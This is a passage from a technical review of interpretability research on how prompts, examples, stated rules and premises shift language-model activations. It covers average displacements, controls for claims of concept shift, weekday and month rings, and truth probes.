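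Padding tokens are unusual input, and real words might behave differently. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, used lists of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", as a placebo for task instructions. They trained a new probe for each prompt, so they measured how much information a probe could recover, not whether an existing probe still worked. On toxic comments and film reviews, probes on BERT generally improved with any prompt, even random words, while probes on GPT-2 got worse with any prompt.

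The prompt's relevance to the task had no consistent effect. For GPT-2 on toxic comments, the score for how well activation clusters matched the labels was 95.4 with no prompt, 94.8 with random words, and 95.0 with questions about either toxicity or sentiment. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are small, old models, and the first two do not use causal attention. The experiment is therefore better evidence that random words should be tested as a control than of how much they affect a current chat model.

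### The average displacement against the displacement of each input

Aleksandrov and colleagues tested whether the average displacement accounts for the benefit of an adapted context by adding it to the original activations. They added it once, at the last token of the prompt, in four layers and at several strengths, and compared it with random vectors of the same length. For the learned prefix, the average displacement and the random vectors each recovered 1.9% of the gain in task score. For GEPA, the average displacement recovered 2.3% and the random vectors 2.4%, with wide margins of error because there was little gain to recover.

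The added vectors in this test were short, between 5% and 20% of the length of the activation. A cosine of 0.50 implies a displacement about as long as the activation, if the activations before and after are equally long. But adding larger vectors did not help much. Adding the prefix's average displacement at every generated token, with the best layer and strength, recovered between 7% and 10% of the gain. Adding the average at full size at the final block pushed the score below that of the plain instruction for all six adapted models tested.

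Using each input's own displacement gave a very different result. The team ran the same comment under two adapted contexts and added the difference between the two activations after block 20, at the last token of the prompt. This closed 0.92 of the gap between the output distributions for GEPA and prompt tuning, averaged over both directions, and 0.83 for GEPA and prefix tuning.

Adding the exact difference is the same as replacing one activation with the other, so the result means that, by block 20, a single activation contained most of what distinguished the two contexts for the first output token. Chen's patches at the answer position alone removed little of a prefix's effect in two of three models, so how much one position carries must vary with the model, the layer or the task. A sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary)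 reproduced much of the transfer, closing 0.87 and 0.71 of the two gaps. The 128 features that changed most closed 0.69 and 0.54, but the team did not identify what those features mean.

An exact patch needs the activation from the adapted run. To see whether the original run contained enough to compute it, the team trained an affine map

δ̂ = W h + b

that predicts the displacement at the final block from the original activation h. W is a matrix and b a fixed vector, with 5.3 million numbers in total. During generation the model had only the plain instruction, and the map supplied a new correction at each token.

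| Adaptation | F1 with the adapted context | F1 with the map | F1 with b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0.633 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.777 | 0.759 | 0.604 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.805 | 0.765 | 0.543 |

The plain instruction scored 0.617 in this evaluation. Relative to that baseline, the map recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix tuning. These figures fell to 81% and 68% when the team trained the map to match only activations, without also matching the output distribution. A fixed vector did worse than no correction for both learned methods. In a test with one training seed, restricting W to a single direction gave 0.596 for prompt tuning and 0.677 for prefix tuning, compared with 0.746 and 0.741 for the full matrix. The useful part of the displacement therefore varies by input and can't be described by a single direction.

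The maps are weaker evidence about how a prefix works. A probe could already read the labels from the original activations, so a map trained on an adapted model's answers may only have learned to pass that information to the output. Aleksandrov and colleagues therefore claim only that the maps transfer behaviour, not that they reproduce the prefix's mechanism.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, took a more favourable view of the average displacement. They ran the same texts or images under two prompts, such as one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion, then fitted increasingly flexible maps from one set of activations to the other. A shift common to all inputs explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers, and patching in the shifted activations moved the model's answers substantially towards the second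 prompt's task.

Adding the same shift to every input's representation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it cannot by itself group stories by emotion that the model had previously grouped by topic. In the experiments, a full affine map was the first to nearly recover the new grouping, and it brought answers even closer to those under the second prompt than simpler maps had. Allowing a nonlinear map brought a smaller further improvement.

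The two studies' results probably differ because they used the averaged vector for different tasks. Switching from topic to emotion changes which question the model answers, and adding the same vector to every input can signal that change. In the comment task, the model already had the right question but needed to make better decisions about individual comments. Adding the same vector to every comment can make a label more likely for all of them, but it cannot distinguish one comment from another. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) supports this distinction. It reports that the usual steering methods act differently from prompts, and that varying the added vector's strength from token to token narrows the difference, though that method still did worse than prompting on complex instructions.

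### One question in front of every input

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, used the displacement to find features without labelled examples. They put a fixed question in front of each input and recorded how it changed the activation at the last token of the final block. Three questions concerned 80 objects, such as a camel, a reef and a violin. Two asked whether the object is found in the desert or in the ocean. The third described a man named Bob who rode a desert animal in Egypt, and asked whether the object could be that animal. A fourth question, placed in front of about 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets, asked whether the prompt was a prompt injection, meaning an attempt to slip malicious instructions to the model.

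They tested how well the average displacement v stands in for the question by adding it to the activation without the question. The normalised reconstruction error is

ε = mean ‖h′ − (h + v)‖ / mean ‖h′ − h‖

An error of 0 means v reproduces the effect exactly for every input, and an error of 1 means adding v is no better than adding nothing.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B, error | Llama 3.1 8B, cosine | Gemma 2 9B, error | Gemma 2 9B, cosine |
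|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Ocean | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Desert | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Prompt injection | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The cosine compares the direction of the added vector with that of the true displacement. LeVi and colleagues describe the effect of a question as approximately linear, but adding the average displacement left at least 59% of the distance uncovered. For the prompt-injection question in Llama, it covered almost none. Prompts from 18 datasets vary far more than single nouns do, so the question may have moved them in more varied ways. Adding each layer's share of the average in turn usually increased the error, to as much as 2.3, because later layers responded to the changes from earlier additions.

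The error can also be low when v contains none of the concept. In the example with displacements (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1), adding the mean reduces the distance from 5.1 to 1, an error of only 0.2, but the whole concept is in the remainder.

Putting the question first also made it easier to predict the model's verdict, meaning whichever of "yes" or "no" the model gives the higher probability, whether or not it is correct. For the desert question, the AUROC of a probe rose from 0.91 to 0.94 in Llama and from 0.86 to 0.96 in Gemma. For prompt injection, it rose from 0.56 to 0.60 in Llama and from 0.62 to 0.66 in Gemma. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they compare the plain activation with the best of several ways of combining activations with and without the question, and the best was picked on the same data. For the Bob question in Gemma, the activation with the question first scored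 0.92, slightly lower than the 0.94 without it.

The low figures for prompt injection are surprising, since the model computes its scores for "yes" and "no" from the same activation that the probe reads. A direction that separates the verdicts almost perfectly should exist, but logistic regression did not find one that generalized to datasets left out of training. On prompts where the model's verdict contradicted the dataset's label, the probe matched the verdict 69% of the time in Llama and 74% in Gemma, as one would hope, since it was trained on the model's verdicts.

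For steering, LeVi and colleagues compared v, the average displacement, with a class-mean direction, which is the average displacement of inputs that received a "yes" minus that of inputs that received a "no". They asked the same yes-or-no questions about 12 neutral objects, such as a piano, and added one of the two vectors at the final block. For the three questions about objects, the class-mean direction changed 11 or 12 of the 12 answers to "yes". This took a vector 30% as long as the activation in Gemma and one as long as the activation in Llama. Adding v changed at most two answers.

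In the numerical example, suppose (3, 4, 1) is the displacement of a "yes" input and (3, 4, −1) that of a "no" input. The average is then (3, 4, 0), and adding it causes no shift along the axis that decides the verdict. The class-mean direction is (0, 0, 2), because subtracting the "no" mean from the "yes" mean cancels everything that the question does to all inputs alike. In practice the average may even point slightly toward "no". Llama answered "yes" to the desert question for 25 objects and "no" for 55, so in the example the average would have a third entry of (25 − 55)/80, or −0.375.

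It is less clear that the class-mean direction represents the desert. At the final block, a vector that favours the word "yes" would also flip the answers, and the desert and ocean directions overlap, with cosines of 0.43 in Llama and 0.36 in Gemma. Applying the desert direction to the ocean question would help distinguish the two explanations. Steering had little effect on free-form answers about neutral objects, which also suggests the direction is closely tied to the yes-or-no format. The direction for prompt injection flipped none of the 12 answers, and at full strength it made all of Gemma's answers invalid.

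All four questions were meaningful, and none had a control of meaningless text of the same length. The errors and cosines therefore reflect the combined effect of a question's content and of adding any text at all.

### Controls for a claim of concept shift

To show that a context has shifted a model's representation of a concept, a study needs a placebo context, a comparison with random vectors of equal norm, matched readout positions, centred activations and a causal test.

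The placebo should have the same number of tokens as the real context and appear in the same position. Fluent text on an unrelated subject is better than padding or word lists, which are themselves unusual inputs. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used "What is the capital of France?" as an irrelevant prompt. A set of placebos, like Chen's random prefixes, is a better control than a single one.

Matching the length also matches the position at which the researcher reads the activation. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits an activation into four parts:

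h = μ + pos + ctx + resid

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions, pos is the average deviation at a given position, ctx is the average deviation of a given text, and resid is the rest. If a word is at position 10 in the bare text and position 60 after a prefix, the displacement includes the difference between the two position terms. A placebo of the same length also puts the word at position 60, so the position terms cancel when the prefixed text is compared with the placebo text. The researcher has to read the representation at the same word in both texts, since the last token may be a full stop in one and a question mark in the other.

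The average activation under the placebo is a suitable mean for centring. Subtracting it from both sets of activations removes the large common component but keeps any shift that the real context causes in all inputs.

Comparing an added vector with a random vector of equal norm tests whether its direction matters or only its size, but this test is easy to pass. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, so random vectors contain almost nothing of the concept or of any other feature. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured a typical cosine of 0.014 in Qwen3 14B and compared an anti-sycophancy vector with stricter alternatives. The vector changed the model's preference between answers by 4.23 points, while 95% of random vectors had an effect below 2.35. That 95% limit was 3.84 for random directions within the eight dimensions along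 which activations vary most, and 4.12 for vectors built from the same pairs of examples with the two members swapped at random.

A weakness of the strictest comparison is that a swapped vector can still contain much of the concept. Four of the 320 swapped vectors beat the original, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid this by averaging the differences between 30 randomly chosen pairs of real activations, which gives a vector with realistic statistics and no intended concept. Luo and colleagues also point out that vectors of equal norm can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they instead scaled each vector until it changed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The average prefix displacement in the comment task did not beat even the simplest random vectors.

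The causal test should change only the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the concept, and check that the relevant answers change while others stay the same. Replacing the whole activation is a useful first step, but it carries over everything else that the context changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A probe on an untrained BERT also classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends also running the complete analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If the effect in that copy is of similar size, it cannot come from a concept learned in training.

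## Can examples or a stated rule rearrange how concepts are laid out?

Language models represent the days of the week in a circle that follows the calendar, with Sunday next to Monday. Joshua Engels and others reported this circle in 2024, along with a similar one for the months. David and Fomin also found a circle for the hours on a clock and a weaker one for the signs of the zodiac, but none for musical notes.

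Many researchers take such a ring to be stored knowledge that the model looks up whenever a weekday is mentioned. They can test this by giving the model a context that contradicts the calendar, either through examples in which Wednesday keeps appearing next to Monday or through a rule that declares a new order. In two studies that did so, the calendar ring survived in one and almost vanished in the other.

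### Comparing a layout with a theory

A ring is a relation among seven activations, so no single projection can score it. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between concepts with the distances that a theory predicts. The researcher averages the activations for each concept, subtracts the mean of all the concepts, and computes a distance for every pair:

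D_ij = 1 − cos(c_i, c_j)

Here c_i is the centred average for concept i. If the theory is a ring of N concepts, the predicted distance is the number of steps along the shorter way round:

T_ij = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, computed on their ranks instead of their values. A score of +1 means the two lists rank the pairs identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

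Suppose the centred activations for the seasons are (3, 0) for spring, (1, 2) for summer, (−3, 1) for autumn and (−1, −3) for winter. The table compares them with the calendar order and with a new order: spring, autumn, summer, winter.

| Pair | Measured distance | Rank | Steps, calendar order | Steps, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, summer | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autumn, winter | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
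| Summer, autumn | 1.14 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Winter, spring | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Spring, autumn | 1.95 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer, winter | 1.99 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The calendar order scores +0.83 and the new order −0.83. If a context swapped summer and autumn, the two scores would swap too. The calendar order scores below +1 only because its predictions contain ties and the measured distances do not. For the same reason, the highest realistic score for seven weekdays is about 0.94.

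### Framing that leaves the order alone

Because of the centring, a shift common to all concepts does not change the score. A context can rearrange the layout only by moving some concepts differently from others, and even mild changes of wording do this. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others, which drew attention to a word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or related knowledge. In 23 models, they measured how each framing moved each word's activation.

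The main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15% of the differences between displacements, so one steering vector would miss much of what a framing does. The displacements were still partly aligned, typically lying 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with 90 degrees for directions spread evenly. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction, and words with many near neighbours in meaning moved less, but these correlations were weak, at −0.2 to −0.4. The pattern was partly shared between models, since similarities between displacements in Qwen2.5 7B helped predict how other words would move in three models from other families.

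These framings show that context moves concepts unevenly. But none of them contradicted what the models had learned about the words, so they don't show that context can overturn a strong existing order.

### A layout learned from examples

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a structure it had to infer. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then took a random walk on the grid and recorded the word at each step. The model received only this sequence, in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before.

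For each word, they averaged the activations at its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages along the first two principal components (the directions along which the points vary most). With enough context, the plot at layer 26 looked like the grid. When they used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides of the ring at layer 26.

To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

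E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if the graph links words i and j and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then, beyond a certain context length, much faster. Larger grids needed more context to reach this turning point.

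The weekday experiment shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar ring, while the third and fourth showed the new one. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but with more examples they came to follow the new ring. The structure that accounts for most of the variation in activations therefore does not always determine the output.

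### Whether the model uses the learned layout

Park and colleagues suggested that the model first rearranges its representations and then uses the new layout to predict. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) offers a simpler account. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the model can predict "bird" the next time it processes "apple". This relies on previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next, and induction heads, which find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In a walk, every word that followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer.

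Previous-token heads could also produce the grid as a by-product, because they mix each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Suppose four unrelated words on a ring start as unit vectors at right angles, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. Adding half of each neighbour's original vector to each word's vector reduces the squared distance between neighbours to 1 and leaves it at 2 between words on opposite sides. One round of such mixing recovered the four-by-four grid from 16 random vectors.

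Experiments that disable attention heads support this account. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30 and destroyed the grid. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid in place, so the grid alone does not produce the answers. Disabling 32 random heads cut accuracy only to about 0.85. The account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the text.

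The layout may still contribute to the model's predictions. Park and colleagues changed the last word's position along the first two components to match another word's. For ring graphs, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% with no change and 17% with a random vector.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argued that copying and structure inference work in parallel. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the activations, in orthogonal directions. When they patched the final activation from a grid run into a ring run, by the late layers the model favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that never occurred together in the ring run. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the patched activation came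 from a run that most likely contained those pairs.

Other tests suggest that models have trouble later using what they infer from a walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave walks to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models continued the walk well when it was in their own partly written reply. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction, although its layout in the activations was just as clear.

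In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule, such as "move two squares down the grid", from worked examples. The best accuracy was about 40%. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates instead of giving a walk, some models exceeded 75%. The models could therefore apply the rule but had trouble using a layout they had only inferred. The words' activations also reflected the grid less clearly in the worked examples than in the walk.

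### Which kinds of examples straighten activations

The effect of examples also depends on their format. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the activations of successive tokens as a path and measured how sharply it turned. The step from one token to the next is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k, and the turn is the angle between two successive steps:

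c_k = arccos( v_k · v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖) )

An angle of 0 means the path is straight. The idea is that the next point on a straight path is easier to predict. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later one.

In Gemma 2 27B, the path of representations from one token to the next straightened in the middle layers for natural text, and much less when the words were shuffled. For word sequences generated by walks on a six-by-six grid, the path straightened more as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the scores the model gave to valid next words rose in step. When the model had to name a country's capital after worked examples, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer did not. With riddles, eight examples made the path through the answer less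 straight.

In one test, Hosseini and colleagues gave each square of a hidden grid four related words, and each visit to a square produced one of its four words at random. The model favoured valid transitions even between pairs of words that never occurred together in its context. Exact copying cannot explain this, though copying from words of similar meaning might.

Straightening describes how activations change from token to token, so it does not show whether an old layout survives. It may also be partly a by-product of mixing earlier words' vectors into later ones. If words were vectors at right angles to each other, the angle between successive steps would be 120 degrees, and adding half of the previous word's vector to each word's vector would reduce that angle to about 100 degrees. The team did not intervene on the activations, so the link between straightening and prediction is only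 a correlation.

### A new order declared in the prompt

In July 2026, David and Fomin replaced the examples with a rule. They told the model that the calendar had been redefined and the normal order no longer applied, then listed the weekdays in a random new order, with the last day leading back to the first. They then asked a question, such as which day comes two steps after Monday.

They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. For each day, they averaged this activation over 36 questions, which combined six wordings with step counts from one to six. The table gives similarity scores averaged over ten new orders.

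| Model | New order, weekdays | New order, months | Normal order, weekdays | Normal order, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| Gemma E4B | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Gemma E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
| Qwen 4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

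Gemma 31B's +0.87 is close to the practical maximum of 0.94. Qwen 9B kept the normal order for weekdays but not for months. Llama 3.1 8B, the eighth model, scored only 0.08 for the new order. Within each family the largest model showed the clearest change, but size was not the only factor, since even the smallest Gemma model rearranged the weekdays more than Qwen 9B did.

The control was a rule that used the same words but listed the days in their normal order. With this rule, Gemma 31B's activations scored +0.87 for the normal order and −0.10 for the new one, so the rearrangement depends on what the rule states and not just on the added text. Shuffling which activation belonged to which day showed that the result also did not come from the large component the activations have in common.

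The questions may have contributed to this result, because the activation is read just before the model names a day. When the prompt only mentioned a day or began a short story about it, the new order still scored higher than the normal one in Gemma 31B, but the gap shrank from 0.90 to about 0.5. The clean ring therefore seems to depend partly on the model preparing to work out a position in the order.

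### A ring or a tree from the same days

A rule can also impose a tree structure. David and Fomin declared one weekday the parent of two others, and each of those the parent of two more. For this tree, the theory predicted that days at the same level would be close together. Its score was +0.67 in Gemma 31B and +0.68 in Qwen 27B, about as high as for a declared ring (+0.72 and +0.71).

They also compared the effective dimension, which is about 1 for points on a line and 2 or more for a ring:

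(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. It was 4.0 for the ring and 1.8 for the tree in Gemma, and 3.8 and 2.1 in Qwen. Relabelling the points of a fixed ring could not change this number.

The result only partly resembles a tree. The days form layers by level, but parent-child pairs are the farthest apart, whereas an accurate map of a family tree would place them close together. David and Fomin therefore claim only that the activations encode depth and some information about branches.

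The models built similar structures from everyday nouns that had no order to begin with, so there was no stored ring or tree of the nouns to retrieve. For a tree with four levels of branching, the depth score was +0.73 in Gemma and +0.63 in Qwen.

### What the model does with the new order

To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin patched the activation of the day in the question. For example, if the question asked what follows Monday, they replaced the activation at "Monday" with that of Friday from the same context. In every case, Gemma 31B then answered with the day after Friday, which was Saturday under the normal rule and Friday's successor in the new order under the new rule. A random vector of the same size produced the replacement day's successor only at the chance rate of one in seven.

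The patch shows that the model reads the day's identity at that token and then applies the order given in the context, but not that it uses the ring to do so. The ring appears at the end of the prompt, whereas the patch was at the day token, where the activations still follow the normal order. A model that just looked up the next item in the list would pass the same test. David and Fomin acknowledge that they have not shown that the ring itself is the cause.

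*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) makes a list lookup more plausible. Zhou gave models lists of facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", then asked about one of the people. The activation after the question depended on whether the relevant fact came first, second or later, and hardly at all on the person's name.

Zhou averaged the change in activation between questions about different positions, then added that average to the activation in a new list with new names. With four facts in each list, Qwen2.5 7B then answered with the fact at the intended position 84% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 36%. Adding random vectors of equal length almost never produced the intended fact.

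David and Fomin's rule listed the days in their new order, so list position could explain part of the new layout. It does not easily explain the closed ring, because the first and last days are farthest apart in the list but close together in the activations. They measured closure by dividing the distance between those two days by the typical distance between neighbours, so a closed ring gives about 1. In Gemma 31B, the ratio was 2.09 with a plain list and 1.09 when the rule included a statement that the last day led back to the first. Mentioning the two days together without that statement gave 2.19. In Qwen 27B, the statement reduced the ratio less, from 1.96 to 1.36.

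The tree is also hard to explain by list position, because shuffling the lines of the rule hardly changed its depth score in Gemma (0.83 to 0.82). A similar test for the ring would be to state the weekday order as separate pairs in random sequence, such as "Friday is followed by Tuesday".

### Why the calendar ring survived in one study and not in the other

Park and colleagues read the activations at the weekdays themselves, while David and Fomin's headline scores come from the end of the prompt. The two studies roughly agree at the weekday tokens, because David and Fomin also found the normal order when they read Gemma 31B's activations there. The new order took over only towards the end of the sentence.

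Their measures also differ. Park and colleagues looked at pairs of components separately, which can reveal a weak ring beside a strong one, while a similarity score over the whole space mostly reflects the larger ring. If the two rings are unrelated and the old one has a third of the new one's radius, the old one will score only about 0.11. A score of −0.03 does not rule out a small surviving calendar ring. But the difference in measures cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the calendar ring held the leading components in Park and colleagues' experiment and would probably have scored well under either method.

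David and Fomin also offer the contrast between examples and a rule as an explanation. Lepori and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models had trouble using a layout from a walk even a few tokens later but did better when the prompt stated the layout. The choice of model is another possible cause. Park and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, the one model in which David and Fomin's rule produced almost no new layout. With enough examples, that model did learn to predict from the new weekday ring, so a rule is not always more effective than examples.

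One experiment could separate these explanations. It would teach the same new weekday order to both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 31B, once through random pairs and once through a rule, with contexts of equal length. Every prompt would end with the same question, and researchers would apply both measures to the activations at the day and at the last token. If the readout position explains the disagreement, both kinds of context should leave the normal order at the day and produce the new one at the last token. If the rule matters instead, the examples should leave the normal order in place at the last token too.

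A further intervention would test which layout the model uses. Researchers could remove the components that carry the calendar ring and, in a separate run, those that carry the new ring. They could then compare the model's answers in each run with its answers after random components of equal variance are removed. If removing the new ring left the answers unchanged, the model would be finding the next day in some other way, such as by its position in the list.

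## Do preceding sentences change whether a statement is represented as true?

There is a standard for how context should affect whether a model represents a statement as true. An earlier sentence should change the representation if it is evidence about the statement, and should have no effect if it is irrelevant. There is no such standard for how far an invented calendar should change a model's layout of the weekdays.

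*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested both cases on Llama 2 7B and 13B and on OLMo 7B. These models are old and fairly weak, so the results are preliminary.

### A premise in front of a hypothesis

Each prompt ended with a hypothesis, the statement whose truth the probe had to predict, and most prompts put one or more premises before it. In one dataset, the hypotheses were answers to school science questions, such as why fog reduces visibility, and the premises were facts that supported the right answer. A model may have already learned this science in training. In the other dataset, the premise and hypothesis described a picture, for example "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet", and the model had no information about the picture beyond the prompt.

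Every premise and hypothesis included a verdict, "is correct" or "is incorrect", so the team could affirm or deny a premise by changing one word. They also replaced premises with unrelated ones, or scrambled them by substituting random letters, which turned "Fog is made of water droplets" into "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". The probes read the activation at the full stop after the hypothesis's verdict.

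The probes included difference of means and logistic regression. Another, which the team calls contrast-consistent reflection, needs no labels. It searches for a direction along which the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each statement are mirror images. The team trained every probe once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses preceded by affirmed premises.

### The premise effect and the error scores

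The premise effect is the probe's probability for the hypothesis after an affirmed premise, minus its probability for the hypothesis alone:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Four error scores express other changes as multiples of this effect. In the example below, the premise is "December is during the winter for New York", the hypothesis is "In New York, days are shortest in December", and the probabilities are invented.

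| Premise | Probability of the hypothesis | Change from no premise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| Affirmed | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Denied | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Unrelated | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Scrambled | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The premise effect is 0.20. E1 is the size of the change after a scrambled premise divided by the size of the premise effect, here 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. E2 is the same ratio for the unrelated premise, here 0.3. Both should be 0, and a score of 1 means irrelevant text moved the reading as far as real evidence did.

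E3 measures how far denying the premise moves the reading in the same direction as affirming it, here 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. It is 0 if denial has no effect or moves the reading in the opposite direction. E4 measures the gap between the readings when the premise is affirmed and when it is denied, here 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

These two scores correspond to two ways of treating a premise. If a model accepts what the text says about a premise, reading that a supporting premise is incorrect should not make it rate the hypothesis as more likely, so E3 should be 0. If a model relies on its own estimate of the premise, it should make no difference whether the text calls the premise correct or incorrect, so E4 should be 0. The scores cannot both be 0 if the premise has any effect. They add up to 1 if the denied case falls between the other two, as it does here.

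A sum above 1 means either that denial lowered the reading below its starting point or that denial raised it more than affirmation did. The first is reasonable for a model that treats the text as reliable, but the second doesn't make sense on either account.

### What the probes read

The table shows Llama 2 7B, at the layer where each probe best classified hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

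| Data | Training text | Probe | Layer | Accuracy | E1, scrambled | E2, unrelated | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypothesis alone | Difference of means | 19 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science | Hypothesis alone | Logistic regression | 16 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science | Hypothesis alone | Reflection | 14 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
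| Science | With premise | Difference of means | 14 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Science | With premise | Logistic regression | 18 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science | With premise | Reflection | 16 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Pictures | Hypothesis alone | Difference of means | 13 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Pictures | Hypothesis alone | Logistic regression | 13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
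| Pictures | Hypothesis alone | Reflection | 7 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Pictures | With premise | Difference of means | 17 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pictures | With premise | Logistic regression | 16 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Pictures | With premise | Reflection | 26 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Real evidence clearly changed the probes' outputs. Logistic regression trained on science hypotheses without their premises gave an average probability of 0.78 to hypotheses that the affirmed premises supported and 0.24 to those they contradicted. When the training text included the premises, the averages were 0.92 and 0.10.

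The premises also changed the readings of a probe trained on isolated statements, even though such a probe might have picked up only what the model knew beforehand. The team found no layer where a probe classified better than chance and was also unaffected by the premises. These models, at least, seem to have no place where a linear probe can read their prior assessment of a statement independently of context.

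Irrelevant text also moved the readings. For probes trained on hypotheses alone, a scrambled or unrelated premise had about as much effect on average as the real one. Training with premises roughly halved these errors, perhaps because it exposed the probes to the general effect of preceding text. The larger model was no better. In Llama 2 13B, on the science data, E1 was between 1.48 and 1.80 for probes trained on hypotheses alone, which means irrelevant text moved the readings more than the real premise did.

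The unrelated premises in the science data are a somewhat unfair test because they are distractors that the dataset's makers had ranked as possibly relevant, such as a statement about bark before a question about tree trunks. A small change in the reading might therefore be justified for these premises, but not for scrambled text.

The fault could lie in the probe or in the model. The model's own preference between "correct" and "incorrect" was less accurate than most of the probes, and scrambled premises disturbed it about as much as they disturbed the probes (0.96 on science, 0.89 on pictures). This suggests that the probes are not the only cause. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that even a truth reading below chance does not by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

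### Moving the premise's activation

Changing a premise's wording changes much more than its truth, so in a further experiment on Llama 2 13B, Schouten and colleagues kept the wording the same and edited the activations. At layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the verdict and full stop of an affirmed premise along the truth direction, towards "false". They then measured the hypothesis along the same direction.

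Adding a vector to shift the premise towards "false" made hypotheses that the premise supported less likely and hypotheses that it contradicted more likely. If attention had only copied the vector from the premise to the hypothesis, both kinds of hypothesis would have moved towards "false". The model must have combined the premise's position on the truth direction with how the two sentences were related.

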